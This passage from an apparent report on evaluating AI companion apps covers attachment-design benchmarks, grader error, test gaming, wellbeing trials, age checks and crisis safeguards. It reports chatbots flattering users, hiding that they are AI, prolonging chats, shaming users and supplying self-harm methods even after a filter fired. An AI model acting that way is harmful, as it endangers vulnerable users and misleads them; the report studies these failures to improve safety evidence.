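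Design that fosters attachment needs a separate test because the individual replies it produces rarely look like emergencies. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a Social AI Design Code with advice from psychologists and from safety staff at AI companies. Its three principles are that a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations at the user's expense. The researchers tested 26 models against nine of the code's requirements, such as not flattering users and not inventing a personal life. They used 322 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and 647 more adapted from the same collection, and applied 3,147 checks to each model's replies.

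Grok 4.7 violated 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, violated 67.3%. Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with three older models and a simulated user. Within three exchanges after the first reply, the models violated 45.9% of the requirements that reply had respected. The researchers regard a violation as a precursor of harm, not as evidence that a user has come to harm.

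The rankings in this test and the crisis test conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro violated about 58% of the design code's checks and Grok 4.3 about 38%, but Gemini was far safer in the crisis conversations. P3 therefore needs separate evidence for each hazard on the provider's list.

### What real users do differently

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied people rather than personas. They interviewed 16 users of role-play companions, then built a platform modelled on Character.AI, with characters based on 500 of its most popular ones. They recruited 102 people who had used such companions before, and these participants chatted for seven days, producing 17,305 exchanges. The participants answered a final questionnaire a week later.

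A filter flagged exchanges that involved harassment, hate, self-harm, sex or violence, and two researchers checked the flagged cases. Participants with little depression, loneliness or anxiety had flags in about 24% of their exchanges, compared with 9% for those who scored high on all three. Most of the flags were for violence and harassment, which in role-play may often be harmless fiction. A provider that counted flags without reading the context could easily conclude that its healthiest users were most at risk.

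The day flagged content appeared and how long it continued were harder to predict among the more vulnerable participants. A test in which the user always reveals the risk at the same point would not reproduce this unpredictability. Deng and colleagues excluded people with serious mental-health conditions, and only 70 exchanges had a self-harm flag, so their data can help a provider simulate everyday role-play but not crises. Their platform ran on GPT-4.1, so the counts do not describe Character.AI.

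### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers run 3,000 simulated crisis conversations on the example app and find no reply that encourages self-harm. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the app fails in no more than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper bound.

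The example app has about 3,000 crisis conversations a week, so the 0.1% bound allows up to 3 failures a week, or 156 a year. Applied to all 60 million conversations a month, the same percentage would allow up to 60,000 failures a month. A percentage that sounds reassuring for a small group of conversations can therefore allow a lot of harm when a provider extends it to the whole app. The 60,000 figure is not a forecast, because people mostly talk to the app about work, films or dinner, and the testers sampled none of those conversations.

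The opposite mistake, relying on a random sample of users' conversations, is worse. Suppose the provider checks 3,000 random conversations and finds no encouragement of self-harm. Only about 1 conversation in 4,600 is a crisis conversation, so the sample will probably contain one or none. Even if the app encouraged self-harm in every crisis conversation, a random sample of this size would contain no such encouragement about half the time.

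The provider should therefore state a separate rate for each situation and test the app in that situation. For example, a claim about adults in crisis who write in English should be tested on conversations of that kind, because tests with teenagers or in Spanish would support a different claim. Testers would need about 30,000 crisis conversations without a failure, with the filter switched on, to support the overall limit of 1 in 10,000 directly.

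These bounds also assume that the tests are independent. If the testers ran 30 personas 100 times each, and the outcome depended entirely on the persona, they would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be nearly 10% rather than 0.1%. The correct bound lies between the two, so testing new personas is usually more informative than rerunning old ones.

### Simulated users are not real ones

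These conversations are all invented, and simulated users may not behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, which made the AI systems look more successful than they were with people. Those were practical tasks. In a conversation about suicide, a simulated user could make the app look safer or less safe than it is. It might accept a helpline number too readily, or it might follow the script into deeper despair when a real person would have logged off.

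Asking clinicians whether simulated conversations look real is only a partial check on their realism. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental-health risk, warns that clinicians may compare the conversations with therapy sessions, although people usually write to chatbots more directly than they speak in therapy. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes comparing groups of simulated and real users on the same tasks, because differences may not be visible in any one conversation. *PSI-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated patients with depression.

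The provider could submit such a comparison using its own records. With suitable privacy protection, it could compare 200 past crisis conversations with simulated ones on message length, when the user first mentions the risk, and how often the user rejects help. It could also replay each real conversation up to a certain message and have the current app write the next reply, as Huang and colleagues did with 229 real conversations. Replaying avoids the need for a simulated user, but the earlier replies come from an older chatbot, and nobody knows how the person would have answered the new reply.

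Whether a reply that looks harmful in a transcript actually harms someone is a question for P4.

### Graders make mistakes

A provider should report how many harmful replies its grader catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags, because accuracy is a poor measure when harm is uncommon. Juneja and Lomidze's grader matched human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if 15% of replies are harmful, a grader that labelled every reply harmless would be right 85% of the time. The provider should also raise its upper limit on the failure rate to account for failures the grader misses. If the grader catches only half of them, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

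Graders also differ in strictness. Huang and colleagues had several models grade the same replies. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of those it checked for prolonging the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3%. The overall ranking of the tested models hardly changed between graders, so a comparison between products can be reliable even if the grader is strict or lenient. But P3 is a claim about an absolute rate, so the choice of grader can decide whether the app meets its limit.

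Clinicians are an imperfect standard too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that three psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated 360 chatbot replies, because some put safety first and others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. Liao and colleagues asked six experts to review the definitions in their rubric but did not publish a comparison of the grader's labels with clinicians' labels, so their exact percentages are uncertain. But the grader would have to be wrong very often, and mostly about the companion apps, to explain the gap between 92.5% and 10%.

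For the most serious hazards, a provider could have people check every conversation. A clinician who spent five minutes on each could read all 3,000 crisis conversations in 250 hours. Two clinicians could read them independently, and the provider could count a conversation as a failure if either found encouragement of self-harm. The provider should publish how often the two disagreed, because frequent disagreement would mean that the definition of failure is still unclear.

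### A provider can tune its app to a known test

Once a test is public, a provider can train its model on the questions or write a filter that recognises them. This raises the app's score but may not improve its behaviour towards users. Small changes in wording can also affect the result. When Huang and colleagues rephrased test messages without changing their meaning, the verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons, though ordinary variation between replies may explain some of those changes.

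Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the multi-turn conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest violation rates on both, violating 20.1% and 24.0% of the checks in the secret conversations. Training on the public messages therefore can't fully explain their good results. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on the public messages but only 14th of 16 on the secret conversations. This drop shows how much a public score can mislead, but it doesn't show that anyone tuned the model to the public messages, because the conversations also test something different.

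A provider could answer this objection by freezing the app's version and then having an outside group write new personas and scripts that the developers have not seen. It should report results from both the familiar and the new tests. Suppose the app has no failures in 3,000 familiar tests and 12 in 3,000 new ones of similar difficulty. If the true failure rates were equal, all 12 failures would fall in the new set only about once in 4,000 times. Once the developers have used the new tests to improve the app, those tests are familiar too, and the next safety case needs new ones.

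### The tested model may not be the product

Huang and colleagues sent their messages to the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds. This is a fair way to compare models, but a companion app adds a persona, a memory and filters, and each can change the replies. The three Character.AI characters in the Singapore study ran on the same model. When the user persona had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the "Bully Cheerleader" shamed the user 4.6 times per conversation on average, and the "Best Friend" almost never did. Once the user persona had a plan, however, the "Best Friend" gave information about methods more often than the other two characters.

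Filters can also behave differently in the product than in a separate test. In one Character.AI conversation, a content filter interrupted only at turn 18, after the user had been describing a plan for most of the conversation. On the next turn, the character continued as before and elaborated on the method. A provider that tested the filter by itself might have recorded the interruption as a success.

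The example app's provider should therefore test through the same screen its users see, with every safeguard on, and state the version of the model, persona, memory and filter. Some test accounts should have months of history, since 40 warm-up exchanges are fewer than many users would have in a week. If users can create characters, the provider should test a random sample weighted by use, plus the characters most likely to cause trouble. Outsiders can repeat part of this work, as Liao and colleagues did without any company's cooperation.

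### What a model change does to old results

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten user messages each, and the researchers ran each script five times per model, which gave 2,100 replies. An automatic grader scored the replies from 1 to 10. The models' empathy scores barely differed, although many users had complained that GPT-4o's successors lacked empathy.

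The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The fall was much larger in a conversation about panic attacks, from 9.68 to 7.64. A provider that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini would probably have caught more crises but given less safe advice, and it could not have seen either change in its old test results.

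The average scores also did not show the worst moments. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for detecting the crisis but dropped to 3.6 at the second and third messages, just as the disclosure began. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with a tool that their own company sells and did not compare its scores with clinicians' ratings, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their exact size.

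Huang and colleagues found similarly mixed results in newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 violated slightly fewer checks overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but its rate of failing to disclose that it is an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher. After any model change, the provider should repeat the tests for every hazard and compare the results message by message, even if the supplier describes the new version as safer. If the provider licenses the model from another company, the contract should require notice of changes and access to the old version until the new tests are finished.

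## Evidence about the app's effect on its users

P4 is the claim that the app's effects on its users stay within stated limits. Tests of the chatbot's replies cannot establish this, because they don't measure what happens to users. The provider also needs to know how users feel, sleep and behave, and how they would have fared without the app or with a different version of it.

### What a transcript leaves out

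Users with nearly identical transcripts can fare differently after they log off. Suppose two users tell the example app late one evening, in almost the same words, that a neighbour is watching them, and both log off after a few sympathetic replies. One only half believes it, mentions it to her husband and sleeps well. The other is certain, lies awake until four and confronts the neighbour in the morning.

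*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Psychiatrists have learned that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and that patients whose speech is hard to follow may be no danger to anyone. People can also deteriorate without receiving an unsafe reply from the chatbot.

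Morrin therefore proposes measuring the person as well as the conversation. The table lists the proposed outcomes, with questions the example app's provider might ask volunteers.

| Outcome | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure are you that this belief is true? |
| Openness to counterevidence | Could anything change your mind? |
| Arousal | How tense or keyed up do you feel? |
| Urge to continue | How much do you want to go on chatting? |
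| Sleep | When did you fall asleep last night? |
| Behaviour | What did you do about it the next day? |

If volunteers answer the first three questions before and after a conversation, the provider can see whether the conversation changed anything. The provider would probably learn less from adolescents and people with severe mental illness, the users it worries about most, because Morrin expects such measures to be harder to use with them. For serious outcomes, Morrin recommends asking users to donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, which show hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

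These measurements still need a comparison. A user may feel lonelier in December than in September because of the app or because of the weather. Researchers address this by randomly assigning people to groups, so that apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by chance.

### Trials that compared versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, producing more than 300,000 messages. Participants were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on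 these outcomes. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied the chatbot's personality more precisely (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to strengthen or weaken relationship-seeking, a trait that includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They produced five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

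The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows are in points on a 0-to-100 scale. The last two are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 SD is small.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
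| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Over the month, the warm versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations rose. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and 23% of participants showed that pattern. They estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional topics with a warm AI, rather than politics with a cold one, one additional person will show the pattern. Among the example app's 2 million users, that would be about 180,000 people. Not all of them would be emotionally dependent, because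 a person can show the pattern without any damage to the rest of their life.

In the trial, users became most attached to moderately warm versions and less attached to the warmest, so a provider that toned down an effusive companion could make users more attached to it. The median model released in 2025 was already slightly more than halfway between the trial's default version and the version with the strongest effects.

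Discussing emotional matters with the AI for a month, rather than politics, left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. Compared with them, the emotional group did about as well and the political group did slightly better, so the emotional conversations may have lacked a benefit that the political ones gave, rather than causing harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

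### Trials that compared AI with something else

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial. Researchers asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on with ordinary life. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of them in the control group, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, so a provider that relied on satisfaction ratings would have reached the wrong conclusion.

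Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered life satisfaction, loneliness and mood as their main outcomes (*Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), so they could not later pick whichever results looked worst. The measured difference was probably smaller than the effect of the conversations themselves, because some people in the AI group presumably skipped days and the control group could use AI too.

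The trial has two weaknesses as evidence about companion apps. Participants used whatever AI tool they liked, and many would never have chosen to confide in one. They also knew which group they were in, and a daily instruction to discuss personal matters could make people dwell on their problems whether or not an AI replies. Fréget himself told *Fortune* that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they cannot tell which replies, if any, had this effect.

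A Canadian trial dealt with the second weakness by having one group keep a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did neither better nor worse than the journal.

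*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games among 183 people over 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a small one.

### Evidence that companions help

The best evidence of benefit concerns how people feel just after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments led by De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative farewells. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people talked to a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would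 help them.

The researchers varied the chatbot to find out why it reduced loneliness, and found that the most important factor was whether users felt heard. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly, and one that was helpful, friendly and empathetic reduced it most.

This is consistent with the Canadian result, because a companion can ease loneliness for an evening and leave the person as lonely as before two weeks later. The evening's relief is still a benefit, and it may be a considerable one for a housebound user. On this evidence, the example app's provider could claim that many users feel less lonely after a conversation, but not that the app makes people less lonely over time.

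Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots have lasting benefits for people who are very lonely to begin with. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Loneliness fell more among those who used Replika than in a comparison group, and the improvement was still there after five months, far longer than any of the trials above lasted. A companion may plausibly help someone with nobody to talk to and do nothing for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend. If so, an average across all users would not accurately describe the effect on either group.

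Fortune's article also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Such results are hard to interpret without a control group, because people tend to join a programme when they feel worst and often improve anyway.

### Why heavy users do worse

Surveys regularly find that people who rely on AI for company are worse off than those who don't. In a January 2026 survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC (2026), 23% of people under 40 had an AI friend, romantic partner or source of psychological support, and such relationships were associated with distress and loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, also reports a correlation between problematic use and symptoms of mental illness.

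At least three explanations fit these findings. The app may make people lonelier, lonely people may turn to the app, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both the loneliness and the late-night chatting. Only the first would count against P4.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants a version of the chatbot but let them decide how long to use it. Participants who used it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The link between usage and worse outcomes is therefore only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

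A cohort study, which follows the same people over time, can at least show what came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and that use predicted later loneliness. Loneliness may therefore lead people to use chatbots, and that use may make them lonelier, which could create a cycle.

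In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second. More intensive use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. These associations were weak. A difference of 1 standard deviation (SD) in intensity was associated with 0.17 SD less in-person time and, through that difference, with only about 0.02 SD lower wellbeing.

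The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time spent with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped going out and then chatted more. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not take part in the second survey. The study understates the harm if the people who were doing worst were the most likely to drop out, and overstates it if contented users lost interest in answering surveys.

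### Experiments a provider could run

Providers can produce better evidence than outside researchers because they control who gets which feature. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer might test a feature. The Google DeepMind researchers randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their questionnaire answers, or one that had no information about them. Participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

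Users' feelings of closeness to the AI changed mainly because they kept talking to it, whether or not it knew anything about them. A developer that had given the AI a memory of every user and watched closeness grow would probably have credited the memory. Before the main trial, the team ran a pilot with 119 people, noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and changed its instructions. Five days is too short to assess dependence, but a provider could run the same design for six months.

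If the provider intends to give everyone a new feature, it can stagger the launch. Suppose the example app's provider introduces a longer memory to a randomly chosen half of its users in March and to the rest in September. Until September, the second half serves as a control group, and nobody permanently misses out. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* describes a study of this design in Japan, in which researchers gave a talking robot to 36 lonely older people at once and to 37 others later. However, once the second group has the feature, no control group remains, so the study will not detect effects that take years to develop.

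Randomly assigning individuals can also give misleading results if one person's use affects someone in the control group. For example, a man who spends his evenings with a companion chatbot may leave his wife lonelier. A trial registered in China, *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, avoids this by assigning whole villages to receive a companion or not. The researchers planned for it to last seven months.

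### How many people a trial needs

A trial supports P4 only if its confidence interval lies within the limit P4 sets, so a finding of no significant difference is not enough on its own. If the provider has promised that a warmer persona will not worsen users' emotional health by more than 0.1 SD, an interval of −0.05 to 0.05, as in the British trial, supports the promise over four weeks. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* reports no significant effect on loneliness from three trials with 95 people on each side, but its interval runs from −2.57 to 1.23 SD, which is compatible with an enormous benefit or serious harm.

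The number of people needed depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a share p₁ of users suffers the harm with the old version and p₂ with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each arm of the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

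Emotional dependence is common enough to study. If 1% of users report it with the old version and 2% with the new one, the formula gives about 2,300 people in each arm, and the example app's provider could recruit them in a week. For a serious event such as a suicide attempt that leads to hospital, the rates might be 1 and 2 in 10,000. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.00029995 ÷ 0.0001², or about 235,000 people in each arm, which is about 100 times as many because the outcome is 100 times rarer.

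None of the trials above is nearly large enough. With about 6,200 people in each arm, as in the French trial, researchers would expect 0.6 events in one arm and 1.2 in the other. If 1 in 10,000 is a yearly rate, the 235,000 people in each arm would have to take part for a year. A four-week trial would need about 3 million people in each arm, which is more than the example app's total number of users.

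In principle, the provider could enroll 470,000 users, nearly a quarter of its total, in a year-long trial. But it could not ethically keep giving half of them a version it suspected of doubling suicide attempts. It would also miss many of the attempts, because a user who dies stops opening the app, just like a user who has lost interest.

A trial can support a claim about common effects such as loneliness or lost sleep, but suicide is too rare for a trial to show that the app does not cause it. Researchers can partly get around this by measuring a more common outcome, such as suicidal thoughts, or by pooling many trials, as regulators did for antidepressants in adolescents. Detecting a rise in suicidal thoughts from 5% of users to 6% would take about 8,100 people in each arm of a trial, and nobody knows how a change in suicidal thoughts among app users translates into deaths. Otherwise,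 the provider has to rely on tests of the app's replies, on its safeguards and on tracking rare harm after launch.

Trials can miss harm to a vulnerable minority even when that harm is fairly common. If 5% of users get worse by 0.5 SD and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.025 SD. The French researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish their trial, enough to detect an average change of 0.06 SD, so they would probably have missed this harm. If the provider knew in advance who the vulnerable 5% were, it could detect the same harm with about 63 of them in each arm. This is a strong reason to run separate trials, closely monitored by clinicians, with groups such as recently bereaved people or people with a history of depression.

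### Help for many and deaths of a few

People disagree about how regulators should respond to this evidence. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that chatbots help many people who would never see a therapist because of stigma or fear that someone will call the police. They say that if providers are liable whenever a conversation precedes a suicide, providers will protect themselves by repeating a helpline number or ending the conversation, and distressed users will lose a place to talk. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the app had helped them avoid suicide.

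Families who have sued providers, and legislators who have responded to the deaths, are on the other side. Morrin describes a case in which a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. On this view, if a design contributed to several deaths, the provider should change it, just as a carmaker has to recall a car with faulty brakes however many people have driven it safely. Regulators don't need to know whether chatbots help people on average to require this.

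Neither the 30 users nor the deaths can show how the app affects the number of suicides. Thirty users in 1,000 is 3%, or 60,000 of the example app's 2 million users. If people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, only about 200 of the 2 million would die by suicide in a year without the app. Most of the 60,000 would therefore be describing relief from suicidal thoughts, which is valuable, rather than a death the app prevented. A survey of users also leaves out anyone who has died. At the same rate, a provider of this size should expect many of its users to die by suicide for reasons unrelated to the app. If the app caused 20 additional deaths a year, the total would rise from 200 to 220, an increase that could occur by chance.

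Those who fear strict rules would need to show what happens to people when support disappears. State laws take effect at different times, so researchers could check whether providers in the stricter states cut conversations short. They could also check whether hospital admissions for self-harm then rise, as Miers and Yeh predict, compared with states that have not yet acted.

Those who want action because of the deaths would need evidence that a particular design contributed to them. A full transcript can show that the app supplied a method or talked someone out of seeking help, and health records can show whether the person was already getting worse. That is enough to justify removing the behaviour, since nobody benefits from it, but not closing the app or banning emotional conversations, which would also take away whatever relief the app provides. To justify those broader measures, regulators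 would need to know that users as a group fare worse than similar people who don't use the app. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, reports that dependency and withdrawal from other people have been documented in some groups of users, but that there is no estimate yet of how much of either the apps cause across the population.

The two sides disagree most about features that may both help and harm users. Warmth is an obvious example. The friendliest chatbot relieved loneliness most in De Freitas's experiments, but warm versions made people more attached in the British trial. A provider could test such features one at a time. For example, it could give two groups the same warm companion but have it plead with only one group to stay. If loneliness fell equally in both groups, the provider would have no benefit to weigh against any harm from the pleading.

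## How well age checks and crisis safeguards work

To support P5, the claim that safeguards catch most of what remains, a provider has to state how often each safeguard fails. Every safeguard misses some of the people or replies it should catch and raises false alarms about others. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so "catches 95%" means little without the false-alarm rate.

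### Checking age without a document

The example app is for adults only, so it needs age assurance, which is any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the app asks users for their year of birth, but this stops only children who answer honestly. An adults-only rating in an app store usually helps only if somebody has set up the phone as a child's.

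In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a US technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) proposes building on such settings with a "child flag" that parents would set once on the device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Adults would not have to prove their age, and the provider would collect no extra personal data. However, the flag is optional, so it would miss every child whose parents had not set it.

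Behavioural inference estimates a user's age from how they use the app. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system uses the times of day a person is active, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT blocks sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm, among other things. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been placed in the teen version and may have to submit an ID or a selfie video to leave it.

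Such mistakes are hard to avoid when most users are adults. Suppose the example app has 60,000 users under 18, and a similar system flags 80% of them and 5% of the 1.94 million adults. It would flag 48,000 minors and 97,000 adults, so two-thirds of the people asked for proof of age would be adults. It would miss the other 12,000 minors, who would keep using the app as before.

### Estimating age from a face

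Face estimation has the best published error rates. An algorithm estimates a person's age from a selfie, but the estimate is often wrong by several years, so operators set the threshold above the legal age. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, anyone estimated to be 25 or older gets in, and everyone else must prove their age another way.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of these algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is updated regularly. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. The table shows how many people of each age the algorithms judged to be 25 or older from immigration office photographs. It includes the algorithms with the lowest, median and highest error rates for 17-year-olds.

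| Actual age | Best algorithm | Median algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

If the example app's 60,000 minors were all 17 and each tried the age check once, the best algorithm would admit about 1,100 of them and the worst about 31,000. A provider that says only that it "uses facial age estimation" could be admitting any number in that range.

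The last two rows show the burden on adults. Even the best algorithm would send 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds to a second check. It would send 14% of all adults if their ages were spread evenly between 18 and 71, but a larger share on a companion app with many young adults. Raising the age threshold to 28 would cut the share of 17-year-olds admitted to 0.7% and increase the share of adults sent to a second check to 19%.

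Averages also hide differences between groups. One of the better algorithms accepted 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, but none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, these gaps are shrinking in newer algorithms, and the lowest Challenge 25 error rate in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take 1 percentage point.

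Officials took most of these photographs, and the people in them weren't trying to fool an age check. A teenager at home can put on make-up, change the lighting and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.9% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 17% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some faces consistently look young. But when Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on one man's daily self-portraits, even the steadiest estimates varied by about two years. A provider should therefore limit attempts and report the error rate per person, not per photograph.

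*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) reports on an Australian government trial of facial age estimation. When systems admitted anyone they estimated to be 16 or older, they let in 73% of 15-year-olds and 59% of 14-year-olds. Those figures exclude two suppliers that performed especially badly. The report still concludes that facial age estimation works if operators add a margin of two or three years to the age limit and check borderline cases by other means. For a limit of 18, wrongful admissions approached zero only when operators required an estimated age of 21 or 22.

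Critics say the trial's conclusions are too favourable. The chair of a digital-rights group resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the trial's preliminary report, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. The Free Speech Union of Australia objects that the trial produced no evidence about disabled people and did not analyse privacy risks effectively. Face estimation can reliably tell a child from a 30-year-old but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, according to the trial's own figures.

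### The cost of asking for documents

Checking an identity document settles most borderline cases because it relies on a verified date of birth. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* classes document checks as a high-assurance method. A check can still fail if a teenager borrows an older sister's passport and the provider does not compare the photograph with a live selfie. Document checks also shut out adults who have no documents. Part D of the trial notes that First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to have them.

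Passport checks pose an unusually high privacy risk for users of a companion app, because they attach a legal name to conversations the user may have shared with nobody else. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warns that its users' conversations could be sold or licensed. A provider can reduce this risk by having an outside company check the document, report only whether the user is over 18 and then delete the image. The provider should also count the adults who give up at the document check, since some may be isolated and would have benefited from the app.

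### From detection to referral

A crisis safeguard works in three steps. First, a detector scores the conversation for risk. If the score passes a threshold, the app changes its response, for example by dropping the character's persona or replacing the reply with a message written by clinicians. The app then refers the user to a helpline, a trusted person or a human reviewer.

A safety argument should give an error rate for each step of the crisis safeguard. If the detector catches 90% of crises, the app responds well in 90% of those, and one in five of those users then contacts the helpline, the safeguard connects only about 16% of people in crisis with help. Counting how often the app displayed the helpline number would make the safeguard look much more effective.

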